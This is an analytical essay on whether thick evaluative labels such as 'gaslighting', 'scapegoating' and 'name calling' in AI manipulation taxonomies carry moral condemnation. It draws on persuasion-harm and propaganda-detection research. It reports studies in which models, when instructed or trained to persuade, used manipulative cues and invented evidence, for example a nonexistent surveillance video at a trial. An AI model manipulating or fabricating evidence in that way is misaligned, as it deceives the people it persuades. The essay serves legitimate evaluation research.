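# Thick evaluative terms as category labels in AI manipulation taxonomies

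## What are thick terms, and why does it matter if a list of manipulation techniques uses them?

An AI manipulation taxonomy is a list of named techniques by which an AI system might influence people in objectionable ways. Researchers draw up these lists to test models for manipulation, filter it out or write rules against it. Many of the names come from ordinary speech, such as gaslighting, scapegoating, fearmongering, name-calling and loaded language. Applying one of these words to someone's conduct normally both describes and condemns it, and philosophers call such words thick terms. A researcher who reports that a model gaslights its users may therefore be stating a finding about its behaviour, judging it morally, or both. If she is doing both, readers can fairly ask what supports the judgement.

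### What developers do with a taxonomy

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, sorts the ways a text-generating model can persuade into six mechanisms. One of them, "manipulative strategies", covers seven items: social conformity pressure, stimulation of negative emotions, gaslighting, alienation or othering, scapegoating, threats, and unsubstantiated guarantees. The list is meant to catch process harm, which lies in how one party influences another, whatever the result, so a developer can look for these techniques without knowing what will happen to the user. Outcome harm results from what the influenced person comes to believe or do, and it is hard to predict. For example, advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and injure another who is already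 underweight.

The paper describes several uses for the list. Red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its failures, can try to elicit gaslighting or fearmongering from it. A developer can give the definitions to a language model and ask it to flag offending text, or can train a dedicated classifier on labelled examples. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Such a classifier can block a reply before the user sees it. It can also serve as a reward model, which scores replies during training so that the model learns to avoid low-scoring ones. El-Sayed and colleagues also wanted monitoring and research on persuasion to inform company policy. They ranked mechanisms by risk of harm to decide which ones developers should tackle first, and gaslighting ranked high.

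Two years later, some of the same researchers used part of the list to measure a model's behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two thirds of them talked with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read information cards. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assign labels in place of a human, then checked Gemini's replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These cues are types of statement that count as signs of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning". When the researchers told Gemini to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, but did not tell it to use the cues, the figure was 8.8%. They treat this rate as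 a proxy for process harm.

They gave two reasons for wanting such a figure before a model's release. Attempts at manipulation can harm people whether or not they succeed, and the cues might also predict which models will succeed. Their own results gave little support to the second reason, since the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. So if 8.8% is worrying, it is mostly because there is something wrong with the cues themselves, and that judgement depends heavily on the labels. The European Union's AI Act relies less on labels because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, its Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

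### An example: the flight on the 9th

In an invented example used from here on, a user writes "I told you my flight is on the 9th", and the assistant answers "You said the 12th; you may be misremembering." In version A, the user did say the 12th. In version B, the assistant is mistaken. In version C, the assistant states a falsehood to make the user rely on it.

The assistant's words are the same in all three versions. A reader with a complete log of the conversation could tell version A from versions B and C, because the log would include the date the user gave. The reader may well be unable to tell B from C, which differ in the purpose behind the false statement. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), gives the everyday name "gaslighting" to the tactic of making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's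 advice. Version C looks close to that. Whether the label also covers A or B depends on the definition, and published definitions differ.

### Thick terms and thin terms

A thick term, such as "cruel", normally both describes something and evaluates it. Thin terms, such as "wrong", "bad" and "ought", evaluate with little or no description. If a speaker says that Ann did something wrong, a listener learns that the speaker condemns what Ann did but almost nothing about what it was; she may have broken a promise or fiddled her expenses. If the speaker says that Ann did something cruel, the listener also learns that somebody suffered, or was meant to, and that Ann either wanted the suffering or did not care about it. Brent Kyle, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, contrasts "murder" with "killing". A speaker who chooses "murder" seems both to state a fact about what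 happened and to condemn it.

The descriptive side of a thick term limits what it can apply to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen observes that a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent also gave herself a certain priority over others. That priority is an application condition of "selfish", meaning something that must be true of a case before the label correctly applies. Much of the difficulty with the taxonomies is in deciding whether wrongness is also an application condition of words like "gaslighting", as facts about what someone said and why are, or whether these words convey condemnation in some other way.

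The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced this sense of "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He adapted it from the "thick description" of Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, which need not evaluate anything. For Williams, thick concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. They are world-guided because whether "coward" or "lie" applies depends on the facts, and people who have learned the concept can agree on whether it fits a new case. They are action-guiding because, when such a concept applies, "this often provides someone with a reason for action" (Williams, quoted in Scanlon 2003, *Thickness and Theory*).

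Terms that combine description and evaluation would appeal to someone compiling a taxonomy. If the list used thin terms, such as "bad replies" or "wrong replies", annotators, the people who assign labels to pieces of text, wouldn't know what to look for. They could look for "replies that contradict the user's recollection", but that purely descriptive label gives no reason to want fewer of them. "Gaslighting" appears to provide both a description and a reason. If Williams is right, annotators can agree on which replies are gaslighting, and classifying a reply that way gives a reason to act on it.

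Scanlon doubts that the two marks fit together so easily, and he bases this doubt on Williams's own position. Williams held that there may be no purely descriptive concept that picks out the same cases as a given thick one, so a person has to understand the thick concept's evaluative point to follow it from case to case. Scanlon objects that the evaluative outlook then partly guides the application, so the claim that the world guides it is no longer enough to secure objectivity. One would have to claim objectivity for the evaluations too. Scanlon is questioning a particular defence of thick concepts, and does not say that nobody can apply them correctly. Still, his objection applies fairly directly to the taxonomies. If an annotator can recognise gaslighting only by drawing on her sense of what is objectionable in it, a count of gaslighting is partly a count of moral judgements, and two teams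 with different moral outlooks could get different counts from the same transcripts.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of thickness that is neutral between their theories. Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a moral realist will think the world guides how we apply "wrong" as well as thick terms. This report therefore uses a loose definition, based on what the use of a term normally does, and leaves open whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or only tends to accompany it.

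### How severe a verdict?

"Condemnation" covers verdicts of different strengths. The weakest is that something is bad in some respect, which need not be a moral criticism. A safety briefing, for example, can be bad because it is tedious. A stronger verdict is that an act is pro tanto wrong, meaning that something counts morally against it but other considerations may outweigh that. The strongest is that an act is wrong all things considered, meaning that it is wrong after every relevant consideration has been weighed.

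An act can be pro tanto wrong without being wrong all things considered. *Weighing Reasons*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of killing one innocent person, which is presumably wrong if it saves two strangers but presumably permissible if it saves a billion. The victim's right to life still counts against the killing in the second case, but the good consequences outweigh it. Similarly, an official might exaggerate the danger of a flood because people will otherwise stay in their homes. One can call that fearmongering, as the taxonomies would, and hold the exaggeration against him, while still thinking he did what he should have done.

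El-Sayed and colleagues claim only that manipulation is pro tanto wrong. They report that writers commonly take this view, because manipulation fails to respect the target's autonomy, and they accept that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh this. Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation as they define it always creates process harm, which makes it "pro tanto harmful". The change from "wrong" to "harmful" matters because an act can be one without being the other. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous foot harms the patient somewhat but doesn't wrong him, while a swindler whose trick fails may have wronged his target without leaving her worse off.

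Not every use of a taxonomy preserves these grades either. A training penalty works rather like a pro tanto wrong, since a reply's other merits can outweigh it. A filter that blocks every flagged reply makes the label decisive, which is more weight than it was given in the list.

### From the label to the verdict

The central worry concerns a very short argument:

1. This reply is gaslighting.
2. Gaslighting is wrong.
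3. So this reply is wrong.

The argument is valid, but perhaps nobody could accept its first line without already accepting the third. Suppose wrongness is a condition for applying the term "gaslighting". A reviewer must then establish that the reply is wrong before she can justifiably write line 1, so the argument gives her no new reason to accept line 3. Someone who doubted that the reply was wrong would also doubt that it was gaslighting.

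If, instead, wrongness is not an application condition, line 1 rests on evidence about what the assistant said, whether it was true and perhaps what the assistant was trying to bring about. Line 2 then becomes a separate moral claim that needs its own defense. It also has to specify whether "wrong" means pro tanto wrong or wrong all things considered. If it means pro tanto wrong, line 3 can mean only that too, and the argument doesn't support the conclusion that the reply was wrong all things considered.

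In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle separates two questions that the three lines conflate. The identification question asks which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question asks whether manipulation is always immoral and, when it is immoral, why. He thinks the answers are related, because any account of why manipulation is wrong presupposes some account of what it is. He also notes that people commonly use the word "manipulation" to express moral disapproval. Someone who identifies a case as manipulation because she disapproves of it has already answered part of the evaluation question.

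Williams gives a reason not to accept the worry too quickly. In a passage that Scanlon discusses, Williams imagines an adviser who understands your situation better than you do and tells you that your plan would be cowardly or a betrayal. This can be a discovery for you. Likewise, a user in version C of the flight example might learn something from a friend who reads the conversation and says "it's gaslighting you", perhaps including that the assistant has treated her badly. Scanlon responds that such a discovery would have to bring some better understanding of what makes an act a betrayal. If so, the user learns from the label because it points to features of the case, and her friend should be able to say what those features are.

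Someone reading a score sheet may not be able to ask the reviewers why they marked a reply as they did. Suppose two reviewers both decline to mark version A as gaslighting, one because what the assistant said was true and the other because she sees nothing wrong with the reply. They have ticked the same box, so a tally will count them as agreeing.

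## How do AI manipulation lists define these labels?

Two reviewers can tick the same box for different reasons when the score sheet doesn't specify which reason counts. A definition could specify this, but published definitions do so in different ways, and a single list may mix several of them.

Most of the wording below comes from four lists. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote theirs for chatbots. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines eleven techniques that people use on each other, which students looked for in film dialogues. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) defines eighteen propaganda techniques, which professional annotators marked in the press. Researchers use both datasets to train and test automatic detectors. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues,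 2026) lists 42 ways of persuading, used to track a model's tactics when training rewards it almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. The definitions fall into four kinds, according to where the praise or blame appears.

| Where the evaluation sits | Example | Wording | What an annotator has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the definition | Scapegoating (El-Sayed and colleagues) | "unfairly laying blame" | Whether the blame was fair |
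| In the name, while the definition also covers praise | Name calling (Da San Martino and colleagues) | what the audience "fears, hates" or "loves or praises" | Whether the audience has strong feelings about the label |
| In an approving condition under a neutral name | Social proof (Wei and colleagues) | "assuming it's accurate and beneficial" | Perhaps whether the majority is right |
| Outside the criterion, which is checkable | Evidence fabrication (Wei and colleagues) | claims that "cannot be grounded in the provided evidence set" | Whether the claim is in the file |

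### Evaluative words inside the definition

El-Sayed and colleagues define scapegoating as "unfairly laying blame for a negative outcome" on a person or group, even if other factors largely caused it. Suppose a ferry captain sailed drunk and sank his ship, and an inquiry blames him. The inquiry has laid blame for a negative outcome on a person. Only the word "unfairly" excludes this case, because the "even if" clause doesn't require that other factors caused the sinking. An annotator therefore has to judge who deserves blame to apply the label.

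Da San Martino and colleagues define scapegoating without such a word, as transferring blame to one person or group "without investigating the complexities of an issue", and treat it as a form of causal oversimplification. Their 2019 definition covers different cases from the 2024 one. A columnist who blames a captain for his ship's sinking before knowing anything about the accident scapegoats him under the 2019 wording, even if the captain later proves guilty. A board that studies the sinking for a year and then blames a deckhand to protect the owners scapegoats the deckhand only under the 2024 wording.

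"Gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), in which a villainous husband sets out to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. Psychiatrists later borrowed the title for cases in which relatives schemed to have someone committed to hospital, and popular psychology extended it to controlling partners. El-Sayed and colleagues take their definition from Graves and Spencer (2022), who describe a "dysfunctional communication dynamic" in which one party attempts to destabilise the other's sense of reality. "Attempts" still implies intent, but "dysfunctional" is a weaker charge than villainy, because a group can be dysfunctional without anyone in it having done wrong.

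The word "dysfunctional" still affects which cases count. A therapist who helps a patient question the voices he hears is literally attempting to destabilise his sense of reality, and only that word seems to exclude her. In the flight example, the definition best fits version C, where the assistant lies to make the user rely on it. The assistant in version B is mistaken and isn't attempting to destabilise anything. But even version C is a single remark, and "dynamic" suggests a pattern over several exchanges.

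MentalManip lists eleven manipulation techniques, drawing on the psychologist George Simon's work on manipulative people: denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalization, playing the victim, playing the servant, shaming or belittlement, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction. The list has no entry called gaslighting. Several definitions contain moral terms. Someone who rationalizes makes excuses for "inappropriate behavior", and someone who plays the victim may be diverting attention from "misconduct". Both terms apply to something the speaker did earlier. If a man comes home at three in the morning and explains that he missed the last train, the annotator has to decide whether staying out was inappropriate before labeling his explanation a rationalization.

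Wang and colleagues define "denial" as when the manipulator "denies wrongdoing" or pretends to be confused about other people's concerns. Innocent people deny wrongdoing too, and only the phrase "the manipulator", which opens all eleven definitions, excludes them. The annotation procedure also excludes them, because annotators chose a technique only after deciding that the dialogue contained mental manipulation. "Persuasion or seduction" can therefore include the use of "logical reasoning" to make others lower their defences without classing every good argument as manipulation. If a developer copied that definition into a prompt without the earlier question, the model might well flag a chatbot that reasoned a user out of a bad investment.

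A definition can also contain an evaluative word without requiring the annotator to share the evaluation. In discussing unsubstantiated guarantees, El-Sayed and colleagues explain that tempting people means appealing to a desire for something "they believe is, in some sense, wrong, inappropriate, or bad". A dieter may believe this about a slice of cake, and the annotator needs to know whether the dieter does, whatever her own opinion of cake.

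### Condemning names over definitions that include praise

The propaganda labels predate computing. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in New York in 1937, taught the American public to recognise seven devices: name calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino et al., 2020), which describes a competition for automatic propaganda detectors, quotes the Institute's definition of propaganda as opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence" other people "with reference to predetermined ends". That would include a campaign for seat belts. The Institute wanted people to notice when somebody was trying to sway their feelings, even for an end they would support, and did not claim that propagandists' ends were always bad.

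In the Institute's list, name calling meant attaching a bad label to a person or idea, and a glittering generality meant attaching a good one, such as "freedom". Da San Martino and colleagues cover both with a single entry, name calling, in their 2019 list. Citing Clyde Miller, a founder of the Institute, they define it as labelling the target of a campaign as something the audience "fears, hates, finds undesirable or otherwise loves or praises". They define loaded language as words with strong emotional implications, "positive or negative", used to influence an audience.

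By these definitions, a newspaper that calls nurses "heroes" to win them a pay rise is using name calling. Few English speakers would describe it that way, and the 2019 definition's own examples ("Republican congressweasels", "Bush the Lesser") are all insults. The 2020 examples are less uniform. In one example of name calling, the World Health Organization describes the coronavirus emergency as "Public Enemy Number 1", and it is hard to see how this wrongs anyone. For repetition, Da San Martino and colleagues use the "I have a dream" passage from Martin Luther King's speech. The label "doubt" covers questioning the credibility of someone or something, which is a large part of a journalist's job.

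In the 2019 corpus, loaded language accounts for 2,547 of the 7,485 marked passages and name calling for 1,294, together just over half. The name calling total can't be read as a count of insults, because the definition also covers flattering labels and the published totals don't separate them from hostile ones.

The list includes only techniques that an annotator could recognise in an article without looking anything up. It excludes card stacking, the selective use of facts, because spotting it means comparing sources. This rule favours definitions about wording over definitions about truth or fairness, though not consistently. For example, exaggeration or minimisation involves making something seem bigger or smaller "than it actually is", which an annotator can't always judge from the article.

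Later revisions changed the number of entries more than their wording. For the 2020 competition, the organisers cut eighteen techniques to fourteen because some were too rare for the systems to learn from. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, and bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum*, and dropped obfuscation. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) has 22 techniques, two of them for images only, and its definition of name calling still includes what the audience "loves, praises". *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) returns to the fourteen, but its definition of name calling requires the speaker to intend the label to evoke emotions "such as fear, hatred, admiration, or praise". Annotators therefore have to judge the speaker's intent, whereas under the older wording they considered the audience's attitudes.

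Grouping techniques under headings made a larger change. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labels parliamentary debates and Telegram posts with the same 25 techniques as a 2025 competition on Slavic languages. It groups them under six strategies: attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call, and manipulative wording. Name calling now belongs to "attack on reputation", which means targeting people to question or undermine their credibility. Calling nurses heroes can hardly do that, so the heading excludes the praise that the older definitions allowed.

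Loaded language has moved to a more accusatory heading, "manipulative wording", which covers language that is "non-neutral, confusing, exaggerating, loaded, etc." and that aims to affect the reader emotionally. A letter of condolence meets that description, so the accusation of manipulation comes entirely from the heading's name. Piskorski and colleagues use a milder name for the 2019 and 2020 lists as a whole, "persuasion techniques", and even cite the 2020 competition under that name, although its organisers had written "propaganda techniques" in their title.

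*PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the six headings to detect disinformation. A language model first decides, with reasons, whether an article uses each strategy, then uses those answers to judge whether the article is disinformation. This beat competing methods by 15% on average across five models and five datasets. The result is compatible with the headings implying no criticism, since emotional wording could be a useful sign of disinformation even if it is often harmless. The researchers also compared prompts on 536 news articles that people had already labelled. A prompt that gave only the six names scored 0.664 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Adding definitions of the strategies and their techniques raised the score to 0.722. The models evidently already interpreted the names much as the list's makers intended, but not exactly.

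### Neutral names with approving conditions

A definition can also express approval. Wei and colleagues adapted a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, sorting its strategies into 31 "aligned" and 11 "misaligned" ones. They define "social proof", an aligned strategy, as highlighting what the majority does or believes, "assuming it's accurate and beneficial".

The assumption in the definition of social proof can be read in two ways. It may set a condition, so that pointing to the majority counts as social proof only if the majority is right and following it does some good. Or it may describe how the tactic works, in that the persuader or the listener assumes so many people can't be wrong. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a user that most people her age keep their savings in cash, but doing the same would lose her money. Under the second reading, this is social proof and therefore aligned.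 Under the first, it isn't social proof, and since it isn't false information either, it may end up without a label. An auditor who follows the first reading also has to know enough about savings to judge whether the majority is right.

How a label is read affects what a finding about it would mean. If social proof includes only accurate and beneficial appeals to the majority, its being listed as acceptable is unsurprising, because the definition already excludes the objectionable cases.

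Few of the other definitions among the 31 use approving words, so most of the tactics are marked as acceptable only by the letter A in the category column. Authority endorsement requires "trustworthy sources", and negotiation may involve a "mutually beneficial agreement". But time pressure means giving someone limited time to decide, "thereby pressuring" them to choose, and priming means using small cues to influence people, often without their being conscious of it. Neither definition explains why the tactic is acceptable.

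### A criterion that an auditor can check

The same paper contains the clearest example of a definition without evaluative words. Wei and colleagues trained language models to act as prosecutors in games built from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Another model played the juror and estimated the likelihood of conviction after each speech. Each game had a fixed set of numbered evidence, so the researchers could define evidence fabrication as making evidentiary claims that have no basis in that set. In one case, about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, a trained model cited a surveillance video from a public house, although the evidence set included no video and the technology did not exist at the time of the trial.

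This criterion is narrower than the entry in the full list, which defines "false information" as "providing disinformation or misinformation to influence people" and doesn't mention an evidence set. The instructions to the LLM judge are narrower still. A claim counts only if it invents a specific fact that someone could check, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. Calling the defendant's behaviour "suspicious" doesn't count, nor does an inference from the evidence, even an unjustified one. Wei and colleagues wrote the rules this way because an LLM judge could not reliably identify fabrication when told only to look for fabricated evidence. With a sceptical juror, the number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six after 100 steps of training.

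The criterion does not take fault into account. "Fabrication" ordinarily suggests that someone made something up on purpose, but a claim can also be missing from the file because the model lost track of what was in it. Wei and colleagues found signs of both, since the models sometimes failed to recognise their own inventions as unsupported. If the flight conversation's log serves as the evidence set, version A passes because the user did say the 12th, while versions B and C, the honest mistake and the lie, both count as fabrication.

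Not every misaligned strategy in the paper has such a plain test. Four of the eleven are "distortive": false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumors. The other seven are "coercive": threats, social punishment, creating dependency, belief coercion, authority impersonation, procedural manipulation and discouragement. Belief coercion is another label that sounds worse than what its definition describes. The definition begins with "dictating the receiver's belief" but then explains this as asserting a specific probability, or the decision that the receiver ought to reach. Prosecutors end their closing speeches by telling jurors which verdict to reach, and few people would call that coercion.

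### The same tactic under different headings

Wei and colleagues write that earlier taxonomies, including that of El-Sayed and colleagues, largely overlap. Both lists treat threats and empty promises as wrong, but they differ on several ordinary tactics.

| Tactic | El-Sayed and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Piskorski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what most people do | Manipulative strategies | Aligned | Justification |
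| Anchoring | Alteration of choice environment | Aligned | No entry |
| Arousing fear | Manipulative strategies | Aligned | Justification |
| Threats | Manipulative strategies | Misaligned (coercive) | No entry |

The lists treat appeals to majorities differently partly because their categories have different boundaries. El-Sayed and colleagues have one entry, social conformity pressure, which covers a model warning that the user's friends will disapprove, claiming that most of society would oppose her decision, or stating what most other people do. Wei and colleagues divide these appeals among three entries. They classify social proof and "injunctive norm" (pointing out what family, friends or society expect) as aligned, and social punishment (forcing someone to conform through group pressure) as coercive.

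The lists still conflict over the mildest case, such as a chatbot saying, "Most people in your position choose the fixed rate." The 2024 list includes this kind of statement as a possible manipulative strategy, and describes the main aim of such strategies as bypassing a person's rational decision-making. The 2026 list treats it as acceptable. Piskorski and colleagues call it an "appeal to popularity" and file it under justification, as one way of supporting a statement. The entry derives from the Institute's "band wagon," a more disparaging name.

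Anchoring is the tendency to rely heavily on the first piece of information one receives. If a salesman opens at £900, £700 sounds cheap. Wei and colleagues define the corresponding strategy as using that first piece of information as a reference point, and they call it aligned. El-Sayed and colleagues also keep anchoring separate from manipulative strategies. They group it with default options, decoys, framing and cherry-picking, under a mechanism to which they attribute only "some inherent process harm", because any conversation has to arrange information somehow and only some arrangements are manipulative. But they define manipulative outputs partly as ones that exploit cognitive biases, and they describe anchoring as a cognitive bias, so a reader applying that definition might well expect to find deliberate anchoring among the manipulative strategies.

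These classifications affect what models do. In one prompt, Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor the whole catalogue, called the 31 aligned strategies "legitimate", and forbade the other 11 as "illegitimate". They also tried training with a penalty for misaligned strategies, which did not cover anchoring a juror or making him feel guilty. A penalty based on the 2024 list would discourage the appeal to guilt.

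Even within the 2026 list, the wording doesn't always determine whether a tactic is aligned or coercive. The list classes an appeal to negative emotions as aligned and defines it as using guilt, fear or anger "and negative consequences" to persuade someone. It classes a threat as coercive and defines it as using "threats or negative consequences" to influence someone's behaviour. A doctor's warning that a patient will lose his foot unless he stops smoking fits both definitions.

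## Is the condemnation part of what the labels mean?

Most people who read that a model gaslit its users will never see the annotators' definition, so they will rely on the word's ordinary English meaning. A taxonomy can therefore leave wrongness out of its definition and still produce a result that readers take as an accusation. Whether those readers are mistaken depends on how the ordinary word is connected with condemnation. Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of that connection the location question.

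Suppose an annotator labels a reply as gaslighting when there is nothing bad about it. If badness is part of what makes the label true, her label is false. If condemnation comes with the word by linguistic convention but doesn't affect truth, her label may be accurate, but she has chosen the wrong word. If the word only describes, and people usually convey condemnation by using it, her label is true and at worst misleading. Philosophers have defended all three positions.

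### Condemnation as a condition of truth

Väyrynen calls the most widely accepted position the Semantic View. It implies that "the assistant gaslit her" is false unless what the assistant did was bad in some way, just as "he is a bachelor" is false if he has a wife.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) sketched how such a meaning might be put together, and Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their two patterns. One of them fits "distributively just". To call a division of goods distributively just is to say that it is good, that it has certain properties of the kind distributions can have, and that those properties make any distribution good. The meaning doesn't specify which properties these are. A socialist and a libertarian can therefore share the word while disagreeing about whether equality matters. The same pattern applied to gaslighting gives:

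> An act is gaslighting if and only if it is bad and has some unspecified properties that are ways of getting a person to distrust her own memory, perception or judgement, and that make any act that has them bad.

An annotator with this definition knows which exchanges to look at, but she can't label them until she decides which ways of inducing self-doubt are bad. She will probably count lying about a date and leave out a therapist who questions a patient's delusions. It is harder to classify an assistant that keeps bluntly correcting a user because it sincerely but falsely believes the user is wrong. Two annotators could agree on every fact about that conversation and still label it differently.

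For virtues and vices, Elstein and Hurka put a further evaluation inside the description. They analyse a courageous act as one that is good because the agent accepts harm, or a risk of it, to achieve something worth more than the harm costs. Nobody can pick out acts of that type without a view about which goals are worth the risk. A version for gaslighting might be:

> An act is gaslighting if and only if it is bad, it is an attempt to make someone distrust her memory, perception or judgement when she has no good reason to, and this feature makes any act bad.

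An annotator can often tell from the evidence in the log whether the user has good reason to doubt her memory, without making a moral judgment. In version A of the flight example, the user did say the 12th, so she has good reason and the label doesn't apply. The label does apply to version C, where the assistant lies. It applies to version B, the honest mistake, only if an assistant can try to make the user doubt her memory without realising that she is right.

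The moral part of this definition is an all-or-nothing condition. An annotator who agrees that the feature always makes an act bad only needs to look for the feature. One who disagrees should never apply the label, even to a blatant trick, because she thinks nothing satisfies the definition. Väyrynen similarly notes that if "chaste" is true only of conduct that is good because of its sexual restraint, and sexual restraint isn't good in itself, then nobody is chaste.

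On the Semantic View, an annotator who applies a label such as "gaslighting" asserts that the model did something bad. If annotators give forty replies that label and a critic shows that ten of them were harmless, the critic has found ten errors in the data. The same is true on the view that a thick term can't be split into components, since philosophers who hold it also think the evaluation is part of the term's meaning.

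### Condemnation by convention

Some words add something to a sentence without affecting whether it is true. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true in the same circumstances as "Shaq is tall and agile", yet a speaker who chooses "but" conveys that agility is surprising in a tall man. The philosopher Paul Grice called this a conventional implicature, "conventional" because knowing the difference between the two words is part of knowing English.

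Someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" presupposes, or takes for granted, that he joined. Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic (2016) think thick terms presuppose evaluations in the same way. On their account, "Sarah is generous" asserts that Sarah gives to others without expecting compensation, and presupposes that giving in this way is good. "The assistant gaslit her" would likewise assert something about what the assistant did, and presuppose that doing this to people is bad.

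If either account is right, an annotator who labels a reply "gaslighting" conveys condemnation even if she doesn't mean to. The tally itself counts only behaviour, so a critic who finds ten harmless replies in it can object to the word, but she hasn't shown that those ten labels are false. A footnote saying that the researchers use the term neutrally would be rather like one saying that they use "but" to mean "and". A technical paper can stipulate such a meaning, but its readers will keep forgetting the stipulation.

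Felka and Franzén argue in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* that neither account fits thick terms. Where there is a conventional implicature, a speaker can easily find other words that say the same thing without it. "Mick came yesterday" can replace "even Mick came yesterday", and "Germans" can replace the slur "krauts". It is much less clear what could replace "rude" or "heroic". "Gaslighting" is also hard to replace. "Contradicting the user's recollection" includes version A, while "lying about what the user said" leaves out someone who achieves the same effect with hints and raised eyebrows.

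Felka and Franzén's argument against presupposition concerns "if" clauses. A speaker can normally put a presupposition into an "if" clause, as in "If Henry came to the dinner, he went to the grocery store before." But "If overt sexual behaviour is bad, then Mick is lewd" sounds strange, and so does "If making people doubt their memory is bad, the assistant gaslit her." Felka and Franzén conclude that thick terms differ from slurs, for which a conventional account may well be right. They don't test whether thick terms convey their evaluations by purely conversational means.

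### Condemnation as what speakers usually convey

Simon Blackburn has at times suggested that thick terms convey evaluation by conversational implicature, in which a speaker conveys something without saying it and listeners work it out by assuming that the remark is relevant. For example, if someone asks whether you are coming to a party and you answer "I have to work", you convey that you aren't coming, but your answer was still true if you turn up later. Blackburn thinks there are no thick concepts, only "loaded words", which describe and which people habitually use to praise or blame. One of his examples is "frugal", which is usually a compliment but is a criticism of someone whose job is to dispense hospitality.

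On Väyrynen's Not-At-Issue View, the evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning but comes with its standard interpretation. When someone calls a show lewd, her main point is that the show is of a certain kind. She also takes it for granted that shows of that kind tend to be bad, although she needn't expect her audience to agree. Listeners know that most people who use the word accept the evaluation, so they pick it up without having to work it out each time.

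If this is right, ticking "gaslighting" suggests a verdict, and the researchers can withdraw that suggestion by explaining what they mean by the label. But they have to explain it where readers will see it. Väyrynen (2009), in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, notes that the evaluation is somewhat independent of what a particular speaker intends. Anyone who calls an act blasphemous conveys that it should be condemned for irreverence, even if she privately means only to classify it. Similarly, an annotator who privately means "gaslighting" neutrally still suggests condemnation, and a journalist who reports the rate of gaslighting without the codebook will bring the suggestion back.

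### Testing four labels

Linguists distinguish these kinds of content by checking which sentences sound contradictory and which implications remain when a sentence changes. This section applies the same checks to "gaslighting", "name-calling" and "loaded language", and, for contrast, to "appeal to fear", which looks purely descriptive. The results below are judgements about English of the sort philosophers have mostly relied on, and some readers will judge a sentence or two differently.

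Väyrynen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it sounds odd to call mockery cruel and add that it was in no way bad for being cruel. "The assistant gaslit her, and there was nothing bad about it" sounds odd too. A listener would suspect that the speaker was joking or didn't know what "gaslit" means. By contrast, "The smoke-alarm advert appealed to parents' fear, and there was nothing bad about it" is a sensible opinion about advertising.

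Whether "name-calling" and "loaded language" condemn what they describe depends on the setting. "There was a lot of name-calling at the stag party, and there was nothing bad about it" sounds natural, but the same remark about a parliamentary debate sounds strained. Similarly, one can say that the abolitionists' pamphlets were full of loaded language and that there was nothing bad about that, but it would be harder to say this of a court reporter's account of a trial.

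The gaslighting sentence sounds odd, which counts against a simple conversational implicature, because speakers can cancel those naturally, as in "I have to work, but I may still come." The oddness doesn't show which of the other accounts is right. On the Semantic View, the sentence is odd because it is a contradiction, but it is also odd, though not contradictory, to say that Shaq is tall but agile and that his agility is no surprise. Väyrynen can also explain the oddness, since a speaker ought to sound odd when she denies outright what her own word leads everyone to assume.

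Where the addition is acceptable, a defender of the Semantic View can say that the word has a second, playful sense. R. M. Hare, an earlier opponent of that view, imagined someone for whom the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun", and a defender can reply that this speaker isn't using "cruel" literally. The reply is less convincing for loaded language in a pamphlet, since nobody is joking.

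The test's result also depends on how severe a verdict the speaker denies. Imagine a wartime courier who convinces a guard that he has already checked her papers. "She gaslit him, and she was right to" is good English, so "gaslit" doesn't convey that an act is wrong all things considered. It may still convey that the act was pro tanto wrong, or only that it was bad in some respect. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because "nothing bad about it" denies both.

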